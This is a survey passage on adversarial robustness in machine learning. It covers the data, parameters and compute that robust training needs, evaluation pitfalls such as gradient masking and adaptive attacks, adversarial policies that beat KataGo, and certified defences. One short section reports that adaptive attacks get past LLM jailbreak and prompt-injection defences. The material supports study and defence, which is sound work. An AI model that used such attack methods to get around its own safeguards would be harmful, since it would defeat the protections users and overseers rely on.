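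Training a robust classifier on photographs seems to take more data than training a standard one. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified attacked training images almost perfectly but got only 47% of attacked test images right. On SVHN, which has over 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. These experiments show that the networks had too little data for the training method used, but not that every method would need as much.

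As the results of robust self-training suggest, much of the extra data can be unlabelled. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) proves that with enough unlabelled data, robust learning can be almost as easy as ordinary learning. In the task with normal noise, for example, unlabelled inputs are enough to locate the two classes, and a label is needed only to identify which is which.

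Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) prove in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that, for both kinds of task, the gap in clean accuracy can still grow with more data before it shrinks.

### Parameters

A network also needs enough parameters to represent a smooth function. The usual measure of smoothness is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that caused it. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider a model with *p* parameters that fits *n* examples with *d* values each. Suppose the labels contain random noise with variance σ², and the model's average squared error on the training examples is lower than σ² by an amount *m*. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, its Lipschitz constant must then be at least

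$$\frac{m}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

The proof starts with a single function *f* with Lipschitz constant *L*, and random labels of +1 and −1. If the inputs concentrate, a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all of them, so it can't be near +1 on many inputs and near −1 on many others. The probability that *f* gives the rarer of the two outputs on an example that needs it is at most about exp(−*d*/*L*²), and the probability that it fits all *n* examples is about exp(−*nd*/*L*²). A model with *p* parameters can represent roughly exp(*p*) distinguishable functions. For one of them to fit the data by chance, *p* must be at least about *nd*/*L*², which rearranges to the law.

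CIFAR-10 has *n* = 50,000 training images with *d* = 3,072 values each, so *nd* is about 1.5 × 10⁸. If the number of parameters *p* equals the number of images, √(*nd*/*p*) is about 55. With inputs of length about 1 and outputs between −1 and 1, a function that steep could cross its whole output range when an input moves by 4% of its length. The square root falls to about 5 with 6 million parameters and to 1 with 154 million. Smooth fitting needs about *d* times as many parameters as ordinary fitting, which needs about one per example.

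That many parameters are also enough to fit the training set smoothly. A function with *n*(*d* + 1) parameters can store every training input and its label and place a smooth bump at each input. But such a function only memorizes the examples and would be of little use on new images.

The CIFAR-10 figure relies on several assumptions that photographs may not satisfy:

- **Label noise.** Without noise, a small model may be able to fit the labels smoothly. The two concentric spheres are an example, since a classifier needs only one number to separate them by distance from the centre. CIFAR-10 labels are mostly correct. If 1% of labels in a two-class task were flipped, σ would be about 0.2, and even a model that fitted every label would have *m*/σ of only 0.2.
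- **Isoperimetry.** This is the form of concentration used in the proof, and the factor *d* comes from it. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removes the assumption. For any bounded data, the remaining bound is of order √(*n*/*p*), which would ask for only about 50,000 parameters on CIFAR-10.
- **Effective dimension.** Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds with *d* replaced by the number of directions in which the data really vary. The estimates of 10 to 20 for a CIFAR-10 class would reduce *nd* to between 500,000 and a million.

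The law also applies only to a model that fits its training labels so closely that it memorizes some of their noise. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a developer can avoid this by stopping training early. Today's most robust networks train on hundreds of millions of images but use each only once or twice, so they may never memorize the noise.

*Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) extends the law to weaker forms of concentration, mixtures of different kinds of data, models with several outputs, and examples that depend on one another. It also derives explicit constants, without trying to optimize them. With these constants, the proven lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of a model with one parameter per CIFAR-10 image is at most about 0.06, even when the inputs are normally distributed and the labels are pure noise. A bound that small doesn't rule out a robust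 model. The law therefore describes how the required size grows with *n* and *d*, but it can't be used to calculate a minimum size for a particular network.

Bubeck and Sellke used their law of robustness to estimate how many parameters robust models need on real datasets, but called the estimates "highly speculative". In Mądry and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. With an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law predicts that 1 to 10 million parameters are needed. This is closer to the experimental results than the rule of one parameter per image, but the range is wide. The experiments also limited attacks by the l-infinity norm, while the law uses the l2 norm. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a robust model would need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared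 with 0.1 to 1 billion in the robust networks of the time.

Size alone does not guarantee robustness either. Peter cites a theoretical study by Bombari and others in which models built on fixed random features stay fragile however many parameters they have, while another type of model becomes robust once *p* reaches about *nd*.

### Computation

Even if a robust classifier exists and the data is enough to identify it, finding it may take too much computation. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* lists four possible reasons why known classifiers are vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. The paper argues against the data explanation and proves that the computational one can occur.

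The argument about data uses a very slow algorithm that tests every classifier in a family on the training examples, under attack, and keeps the best. If the family contains a robust classifier, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the family's size. For a family of 2³⁰⁷² classifiers, the algorithm would need a few thousand examples, multiplied by a factor that depends on the accuracy wanted. But it would have to test more than 10⁹²⁴ classifiers.

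For some tasks, no algorithm of a very broad type can do much better. In one such task, two classes differ only along a few hidden directions of a high-dimensional space. Along each hidden direction, the values of one class cluster at regularly spaced positions, and those of the other cluster in the gaps between them. In all the remaining directions, both classes are normally distributed noise. Someone who knew the hidden directions could separate the classes by a wide margin, but to anyone else both look like noise, because the clusters are arranged so that the averages of the values, their squares, their cubes and many higher powers match those of a normal distribution.

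The construction then adds one more value to every input, 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other. Ordinary training can use this value to classify everything correctly. An attacker who can change this value by more than ρ makes it useless, so the classifier has to rely on the hidden directions.

The proof of hardness covers algorithms that learn by statistical queries. Each query returns the average of some quantity over the data, with a small error, and the algorithm never uses individual examples. Most common training methods fit this description, including stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. The paper proves that these algorithms need a number of queries exponential in a power of *d*, even if the answers are far more precise than any realistic dataset could provide. The proof does not cover methods that compare individual examples, such as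 nearest-neighbour classifiers, though the researchers believe the task is hard for these methods too.

It is unclear whether any natural task is like this. On the constructed task, an efficient query algorithm can't find a robust classifier that does even slightly better than chance, whereas adversarial training with ordinary gradient methods has steadily improved robustness on CIFAR-10. Photographs must therefore contain robust signals that are easy to find. Some of the remaining errors could still depend on signals that are hard to find, but nobody has proved or disproved this. The researchers say the most important open question for their thesis is whether natural tasks are hard in this way.

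### The measured cost on CIFAR-10

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how data, model size and compute together affect robustness. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million images. CIFAR-10 is far too small for this, so they used artificial images from seven generator settings. They measured image quality by FID, a statistical distance between artificial and real images, which ranged from 35.5 for the worst setting to 1.65 for the best. The study took more than 10²² arithmetic operations.

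Robust training takes a lot of compute, partly because every update includes an attack. An ordinary update takes about as much compute as running the network three times. With a ten-step attack and the TRADES loss, an update takes about as much as running it 27 times, or nine times the compute of an ordinary update.

The researchers then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training images:

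$$L = \frac{A}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.23}} + E.$$

For artificial images as good as real ones (an FID of zero), the fit gives *A* = 6.69, *B* = 9.89 and *E* = 0.48. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, and *E* is the loss that remains when both are infinite. Worse images raise *E*. A straight line fitted to the trained networks converts loss into robust accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 1.26 - 0.75L.$$

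Robust accuracy is predicted to plateau at about 90%, which corresponds to a loss of 0.48. With images from the best generator, *E* is about 0.56 and the plateau is about 84%.

The formula was useful for prediction within the range of the experiments. It showed that the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was probably too large for its dataset. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same amount of compute, raised robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59%. The largest network had 366 million parameters, and training it on 500 million images, some of them repeats, took over 10²¹ operations. The formula gives a robust accuracy of about 74% for this network, which reached 73.71% on AutoAttack, the set of four attacks that RobustBench uses.

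The compute needed for further gains grows quickly because the exponents are small. Halving the first term takes about 18 times as many parameters, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images, so halving both takes roughly 360 times the compute. If we started from the largest network and kept the same image quality, halving both terms would add about 5 percentage points.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. That is around 700 million times the compute of their largest run, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024. By their formula, the best use of this compute would be to train a network with about 3 trillion parameters on 45 trillion images, for a task that only involves sorting tiny pictures into ten classes. The estimate assumes current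 training methods, and a better algorithm could lower it greatly.

Published results have improved only slightly since then. The record in Bunzel's July 2026 comparison is 75.28%, though the comparison includes no model from after 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' network first, probably because it uses an older copy of the ranking. Either way, the record is at most 1.6 points above their result. This fits the prediction of slow progress, but it could also mean that researchers have moved on to other problems.

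### Whether networks or the benchmark cause the plateau

The plateau could be a limit on what networks can learn, or some attacked images may no longer show what their labels say. Bartoldson and colleagues favour the second explanation because the human labellers in their study reached about the same level. Three people correctly labelled an average of 64% of the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best network. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, almost exactly the predicted plateau.

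The match is less impressive than it looks, because both numbers are uncertain. The plateau is an extrapolation from networks with robust accuracies below about 75%. A second version of the formula, fitted to more of the data, gives *E* = 0.52, which lowers the plateau to about 87%. The networks also trained with label smoothing, which rewards about 90% confidence in the right answer instead of certainty. Even a network that got every image right would therefore have some loss left, so *E* doesn't measure only errors. The 90% figure also assumes that the linear relationship between loss and accuracy holds far beyond the data.

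Part of the 10% human error has nothing to do with the attack, because the photographs were difficult to begin with. The labellers did about 25% worse on the attacked images than on the originals, which implies that they also mislabelled more than a tenth of the originals. The stricter count of invalid images is 727, or about 7% of the test set. Without those images, average human accuracy is 96.46% by the same calculation.

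The test was also easier for people than for the network, because the attack targeted only the network. The 90% figure therefore does not measure human robustness.

The invalid images still guarantee some limit below 100%, because a classifier is marked correct on them only if it gives a label that no longer fits. Bartoldson and colleagues suspect that the weaker attacks used in training produce invalid images too. When they applied the ten-step training attack to a test picture of a horse, the result looked like a cross between a horse and a dog.

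At present, however, most of the errors are the network's failures rather than flaws in the benchmark. The best network in the study misclassified 26.3% of the attacked images. Invalid images made up 7.3 percentage points of this, and the other 19 points were images that people could still recognize. Better data, architectures or training methods could reduce those 19 points. If accuracy on attacked images approached 90%, invalid images would probably make up most of the remaining errors.

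To separate the two causes, researchers could remove the invalid images and fit the formula again. If the plateau rose to nearly 100%, the benchmark would be responsible for the original plateau. They would have to repeat the labelling for each network, because every attack produces different images. Bartoldson and colleagues cite work by Gaziv and others, who found that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. The share of invalid images may therefore rise as networks become more robust, which would lower the highest score a network can reach on this benchmark.

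## How robustness is measured and why it is overstated

Most of the robust accuracies quoted so far came from attacking a network and counting the test images it still labelled correctly. A better attack may make the network mislabel some of those images, so the measured figure is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, as Salvatore and colleagues note.

Write *R*(*A*) for the share of test images that a network labels correctly under every attack in a collection *A*. Adding another attack *b* can only lower it:

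$$R_{\text{true}} \;\le\; R(A \cup \{b\}) \;\le\; R(A).$$

When a model is tested with several attacks, an image should count as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. Suppose one attack fools the model on images 1 to 40 out of 100, and another fools it on images 31 to 70. Each attack alone leaves 60% accuracy, but an attacker who can use both fools the model on 70 images, so 30% is a better estimate of its robust accuracy.

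Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, so a defender has to show that none does. Without a proof, a defender can only report attacks that failed. The developers of a defence usually run those attacks themselves, and a badly tuned attack makes their defence look more robust.

### Hidden gradients

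Most attacks follow the gradient, so a defence can score well by making the gradient useless, even if harmful changes to the input remain just as common. One such defence, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.67 both become six ones followed by four zeros. Almost any tiny change leaves the code unchanged, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. But an attacker who may move each value by 0.031 can still push 0.69 past 0.7 and change the code.

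A network that combined thermometer encoding with adversarial training had a reported robust accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues attacked it by replacing the encoding with a smooth approximation only when they computed gradients. Accuracy fell to 30%, below the 47% that Mądry and colleagues' network kept without any encoding. The encoding had weakened the attacks used in training, as gradient masking did in Tramèr and Boneh's networks.

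Randomness can hide a gradient too. Another defence resized and padded each image at random, and its developers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack. They called an attack that covered more of the random choices "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random draws, and accuracy fell to zero. In other defences, the input passes through such a long chain of calculations that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes extremely large.

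Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that were claimed to be robust to white-box attacks but had no proof. Seven relied on hiding gradients, and the team's new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The other two used adversarial training, and the more modest claims made for them held up.

The same paper lists five signs that a defence may be hiding its gradient:

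- A single-step attack works better than one that repeats the step.
- A black-box attack works better than a white-box one.
- The attack sometimes fails even when it may change the image without limit.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack missed.
- Raising the limit on changes does not raise the attack's success rate.

Thermometer encoding showed the second sign. Adversarial examples made for a different network cut its accuracy to 67%, while the developers' white-box attack left it at 80%. Researchers later began to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that the list misses some cases, so passing it does not prove that a defence is sound. They focused mainly on defences that inject noise into the network.

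### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is one designed against a finished defence by someone who knows how the defence works. Almost no papers on defences included one in 2017, but by 2020 nearly all did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues tested whether this had stopped papers from overstating robustness. They attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences and reduced the accuracy of every one to well below what had been claimed. Most of the thirteen added no robustness.

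The team needed no new techniques, and its attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. Many developers had reused an attack that defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had designed the attack to maximize a quantity that poorly predicted whether the network would make an error, so the attack could have failed even if it found the maximum. The team picked the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for defences in general. But it does show that a paper's claim to have tested against adaptive attacks was weak evidence of robustness in 2020, even if the paper had passed peer review.

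### AutoAttack

The standard response was a fixed test with nothing for the developer to tune. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which RobustBench uses. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that start with large steps and halve them when progress stalls. The third searches for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth uses no gradients; it tries random changes and keeps those that help the attack. A model counts as robust on an image only if all four attacks fail.

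The two gradient-descent attacks maximise different losses because the usual loss has a weakness that a defence can trigger by accident. If a network scores the right class 10 points above the only other class, it gives the wrong class a probability of about 0.00005. Multiplying every score by 20 changes no decision, so the network is as robust as before. But the probability of the wrong class falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient also becomes zero, so the attack stops changing the input. Croce and Hein's second loss divides one difference between scores by another, so the scale cancels out.

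Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, which combines four attacks, on 49 published models with no random component. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. One model used a defence that switches off all but the most active units in each layer, which makes the output jump when the input changes slightly. Its developers had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. The attack that searches for the smallest successful change found no adversarial examples, but a random search cut accuracy to 20.4%, and all four attacks together cut it to 18.5%. Mądry and colleagues' network lost only 3 points, from 47% to 44%.

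Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each defence needs its own. AutoAttack doesn't refute this, since its four attacks are fixed and public, and a developer can build a defence that stops only those four, deliberately or not. Croce and Hein, who created AutoAttack, offer it only as a "minimal test" for new defences. RobustBench allows for this by listing both a model's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy that anyone is known to have found, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes. The records of 73.71% and 75.28% on CIFAR-10 are still only upper bounds on robust accuracy, but they are fairly credible, since adversarial training has survived years of attempts to break it.

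*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) tests whether the course of an attack reveals more than its final result. Durgule recorded every step of projected gradient descent against small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. Two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves at an attack limit of 0.1, but their robust accuracies at that limit were 73% and 75%, so similar curves are expected. The paper compares these curves with robust accuracies of 8% and 68%, which apply at a limit of 0.2, so the comparison doesn't show that loss curves miss a large difference in robustness.

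The robust accuracy of the network trained at the lower limit fell from 73% to 8% when the limit doubled. Robust accuracy measured at one limit can therefore be nearly useless for predicting robust accuracy just beyond it.

### Language models

The pattern has continued with language model safeguards. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks get past defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections.

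*Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) argues that the field has moved to harder problems before solving the easy ones. Progress was slow even on robustness to small changes to images, which the paper calls a "toy" problem, and poor evaluations often held it back. The paper argues that the problems with language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

There is a strong case that robustness is harder to define for a general-purpose model than for a model with a single task. Developers of a general-purpose model have to decide which replies count as failures, and they may reasonably disagree. Robustness is also harder to achieve, partly because adversarial training has to search the perturbation set, and a search through all possible text can't take the tiny steps that work on pixel values.

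Both difficulties affect evaluation. If two teams use different judges and let their attackers send different kinds of text, a drop in the reported attack success rate from 20% to 5% could come from a better safeguard, a more lenient judge or a weaker attacker. This argument doesn't fully support the title, though, because if nobody can measure progress reliably, it is also hard to show that there has been none.

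### Superhuman Go programs

Go is a good place to test whether these failures disappear as systems become more capable, because the best programs are far stronger than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest program available to the public. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Before each move it examines possible continuations, and its strength grows with the number it examines, which Go programmers call visits.

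The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones. The adversary learned only from its own moves. It planned ahead by querying KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query the network on any position but had no access to the parameters.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This worked only when KataGo used little or no search. The researchers added a rule against such passes, and the adversary lost all 1,000 of its next games. They then repeated the training against the patched program, which produced a second adversary with a new strategy. This adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning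 typically stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

Training the second adversary took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which the researchers estimate KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits per move, which take over an hour on high-end home hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games (95% confidence interval about 58% to 84%).

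The adversary loses to amateur Go players but beats KataGo, which beats professionals. A human expert on the team learned its strategy by studying its games, then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

A Go program can play strongly and still be exploitable because playing strength is an average over the positions that come up in play. When a program trains against itself, both sides avoid the same positions, and a misjudgement in a position that neither side reaches does not affect the result. If KataGo badly misjudged one in a billion of the positions that arise in its normal games, its strength against ordinary opponents would hardly suffer, but an opponent who could steer the game into such a position would win nearly every time. In theory, an idealised form of self-play converges to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but Go has about 10¹⁷² possible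 positions, and real training covers almost none of them.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences, calls robustness "orthogonal to performance" for this reason. That is slightly too strong for Go, where extra search made KataGo both a better player and harder to exploit, though the gain in robustness was small for the amount of search used.

### Attempts to defend KataGo

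*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tests three defences and explains why Go should be an easy case. An attacker can make only legal moves, and so has much less freedom than someone altering an image. Because the game is a contest between two opponents, robustness need not reduce playing strength. The defences also had a clear goal, since a person can explain to a beginner how to avoid losing the ring of stones.

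In the first defence, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games from positions that contained the ring trick. The second alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small patches, with a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The researchers then trained new adversaries against each defended program:

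| Defended program | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The two results for the nine-round defence come from different adversaries. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, so the defence did make attacks require more resources. All the adversaries in the table used versions of the ring trick that look similar to humans. Another adversary used an unrelated trick that makes KataGo give away two stones for no benefit, and won 91% of games at 512 visits against the December 2023 program.

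Defending KataGo against any one adversary took little compute. After training on ring positions, it never lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained that adversary further, using 8% as much compute as the defence had taken, and its win rate rose from 0% to 92%. They think that training against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work, but finding new attacks was the bottleneck, taking 18 times as much compute as training the defender in the nine-round experiment. They did not test methods that train a population of different players, which might expose such attacks earlier.

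Wang and colleagues concede that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. But the results show that superhuman average skill is not enough for robustness, and make it doubtful that a defence will hold just because the target is narrow and well understood.

### What a credible claim has to state

A claim of robustness means little unless it specifies a threat model. Athalye and colleagues give the example of 90% accuracy when no pixel value changes by more than 0.031 and the attacker has full white-box access. That claim can be tested, and a single attack that lowers accuracy below 90% within those limits refutes it. Athalye and colleagues add that a threat model should at least assume the attacker knows the network's design and training method and can send it queries.

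How much computing power to allow the attacker is more contentious. Athalye and colleagues reject artificial caps, because a defence that makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one has not made the network more robust. Tseng and colleagues treat the compute needed to train a winning adversary as one measure of robustness. The two positions are compatible if the developer reports how much compute the attack used and compares it with what a real attacker could obtain. A tenfold increase might deter most attackers if the attack already took a year on a large cluster, but it is irrelevant to security if the attack took one second.

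Anyone claiming robustness should also report who designed the adaptive attacks, what the designers knew about the defence, and what they tried without success. If the developers change the defence in response to an attack, testing has to start again on the new version. Publishing the code and the trained model lets outsiders keep looking for attacks that work.

Finally, papers usually report the uncertainty that comes from the choice of test images, but not the uncertainty that comes from the possibility of a better attack. With 10,000 test images, a robust accuracy of 73.71% has a sampling error of about 0.9 percentage points either way. A better attack can only lower the figure, and can lower it by far more than that. In May 2023, the original ring adversary won none of 50 games against a KataGo network that had trained on ring positions. By the usual statistics, its true win rate was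 very probably below 6%. After further training against that network, it won 47% of 400 games, even though KataGo was searching 128 times as many positions per move as in the first test.

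## Guarantees and their limits

Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, but certificates give a lower bound. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model labels correctly and for which someone has computed a certificate, a proof that no allowed change alters the output:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

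No future attack within the stated limits can push a model below its certified accuracy.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate holds for one input, one perturbation set and one model. A certificate for changes of up to 8/255 in each pixel value does not cover moving a photograph sideways by one pixel, which can change many values by far more. Retraining the model changes its parameters and invalidates every earlier certificate. Each new input also needs its own proof, which a system can compute during use only if the method is fast enough.

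*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes that a certificate proves a model's answer is stable, not that it is correct. If a model confidently mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, the certificate guarantees that it will make the same mistake on every nearby image. Some certified models have therefore given provably stable but wrong answers on images whose content had changed.

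Being robust is also different from being certifiable. An adversarially trained network may resist every attack even if no one can prove that it does. A linear classifier with weights *w* and offset *b* is trivial to certify, because the l2 distance from an input *x* to the nearest point where the label changes is |*w·x* + *b*| / ‖*w*‖, but that distance may be tiny.

### Exact verification

An exact verifier either proves that no allowed change to the input alters the output or finds one that does. This is hard because each ReLU can either pass its input through or output zero. Once we know which state each ReLU is in, the network is linear and standard methods can check it quickly, but *n* ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states.

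Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, prove that checking such properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Their proof turns a famously hard logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, 3-SAT, gives a list of conditions, each of which requires at least one of three statements to be true, and asks whether all the conditions can hold together. Each statement becomes an input, 1 for true and 0 for false. For each condition on inputs *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃, one ReLU computes

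$$1 - \max(0,\; 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3),$$

which is 1 if any of the three is true and 0 otherwise. The network then adds up these results. With 50 conditions, it can output 50 only if the puzzle has a solution, so a fast verifier for all networks would also be a fast solver for all such puzzles.

Attackers have an advantage because anyone can check a successful attack by running the network once on the altered input, whereas a certificate has to show that no possible change would succeed.

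The theorem concerns the worst case, and real networks can be easier to verify. Katz and colleagues' program handles a ReLU's two states separately only when it has to, and they found that it could often ignore most of the ReLUs. They used it on 45 prototype collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft, where each network had 300 ReLUs. Among other things, they proved that a network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and on a collision course. Image classifiers are far larger. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports that no exact method had by then gone beyond about 100,000 ReLUs, and that networks of that size had to be trained in a way that limited what they could learn.

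### Bounds that loosen with depth

Interval bound propagation takes less computation because it computes a range for each unit instead of tracking combinations of ReLU states. It starts with the range within which the attacker may change each pixel and calculates the lowest and highest values each unit in the first layer could take. It then uses those ranges to bound the second layer, and continues layer by layer to the output. If the lowest possible score for the right class is still above the highest possible score for every other class, the image is certified. The computed ranges can be wider than the values the units can actually take, so the method can fail to certify a robust image, but it never certifies an image that the attacker could cause the network to misclassify.

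The ranges widen because interval propagation ignores how units depend on one another. Suppose two units have values *a* and *b*, each between −1 and 1, and a layer replaces them with (*a* + *b*)/√2 and (*a* − *b*)/√2. Each result lies between −1.41 and 1.41. A second identical layer restores *a* and *b*, so the true range is again −1 to 1. Interval propagation gives −2 to 2, because it assumes that both intermediate values can reach their maximum together, although one is zero whenever the other is at its maximum. After 20 such layers, the true range is still −1 to 1, but the computed range is −1,024 to 1,024.

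Developers can train a network so that its ranges stay narrow. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes interval bounds as the method of choice for this because they are easy to optimize, even though they are loose. Verification after training combines tighter bounds with branch and bound, which splits the problem according to whether a chosen ReLU is on or off and bounds each half separately. With enough splits the answer becomes exact, but the number of cases can again grow exponentially.

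Another approach is to limit the network's Lipschitz constant *L*. If the top class scores *m* points more than the runner-up, no change to the input with an l2 norm below *m*/(√2 *L*) can alter the label. This bound is the certified radius, and computing it takes a single run of the network. With *L* = 1 and a lead of 0.9, the radius is 0.64.

The usual estimate of *L* is the product of the individual layers' constants, and Brau and colleagues call it overly pessimistic for ordinary networks. If one layer doubles *a* and halves *b*, and the next does the reverse, the two together change nothing, yet the product of their constants is 4. The estimate is much better if every layer preserves lengths, as in the 20-layer example, because the product is then exactly 1 at any depth. Designers therefore build certifiable networks from such layers.

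### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network at all. It turns any base classifier into a new one that takes a vote over noisy copies of the input. Cohen and colleagues' procedure has four steps:

1. Train the base classifier on images with normally distributed noise of standard deviation *s* added to every value.
2. Given a new image, classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as the candidate.
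3. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies, count how many get the candidate class, and use the count to compute a number *p* that is very probably below the true probability of that class.
4. If *p* is above one half, return the class with a certified l2 radius of *s* × Φ⁻¹(*p*). Otherwise, abstain.

To derive the radius, suppose that a share *p* of the noisy copies of a photograph get the label "cat", and an attacker moves the photograph by a distance *r*. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The worst possible base classifier would have a flat boundary at right angles to the move, so that as many copies as possible cross it. (The same flat-sided shape is the extreme case in the concentration theorems.) This boundary lies *s* × Φ⁻¹(*p*) from the original photograph, so after the move the share of copies labelled "cat" is at least

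$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{s}\right).$$

"Cat" keeps its majority as long as this is above one half, which is true whenever *r* is less than *s* × Φ⁻¹(*p*). Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from *p* alone.

With *s* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16. The noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of about 28, so the certificate covers changes about 4% as long as the noise.

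The guarantee is probabilistic because *p* is estimated from a sample. Cohen and colleagues allowed a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. At that error rate, *p* is only 0.99993 even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, so the radius is at most 3.8*s*. Reaching 5*s* would take about 24 million copies.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues chose the best noise level for each radius:

| l2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Noise *s* |
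|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 57% | 37% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 57% | 19% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 44% | 12% | 1 |

More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognize. Each ImageNet certificate took 110 seconds on a 2018 graphics card, and each CIFAR-10 certificate took 15 seconds. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of ordinary images because the vote was too close.

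### The dimension barrier

The radius of 1.16 is measured in the l2 norm, while the usual benchmarks limit the change to each value, which is the l-infinity norm. Changing all *d* values by ε gives an l2 norm of ε√*d*, so the certificate covers l-infinity changes of up to 1.16/√*d*. That is about 5.4/255 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, but only 0.8/255 for a typical ImageNet input, which has 150,528.

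Certifying the usual radius of 8/255 with *p* = 0.99 would require noise with a standard deviation of 0.75 on CIFAR-10 and 5.2 on ImageNet, on a scale where pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1.

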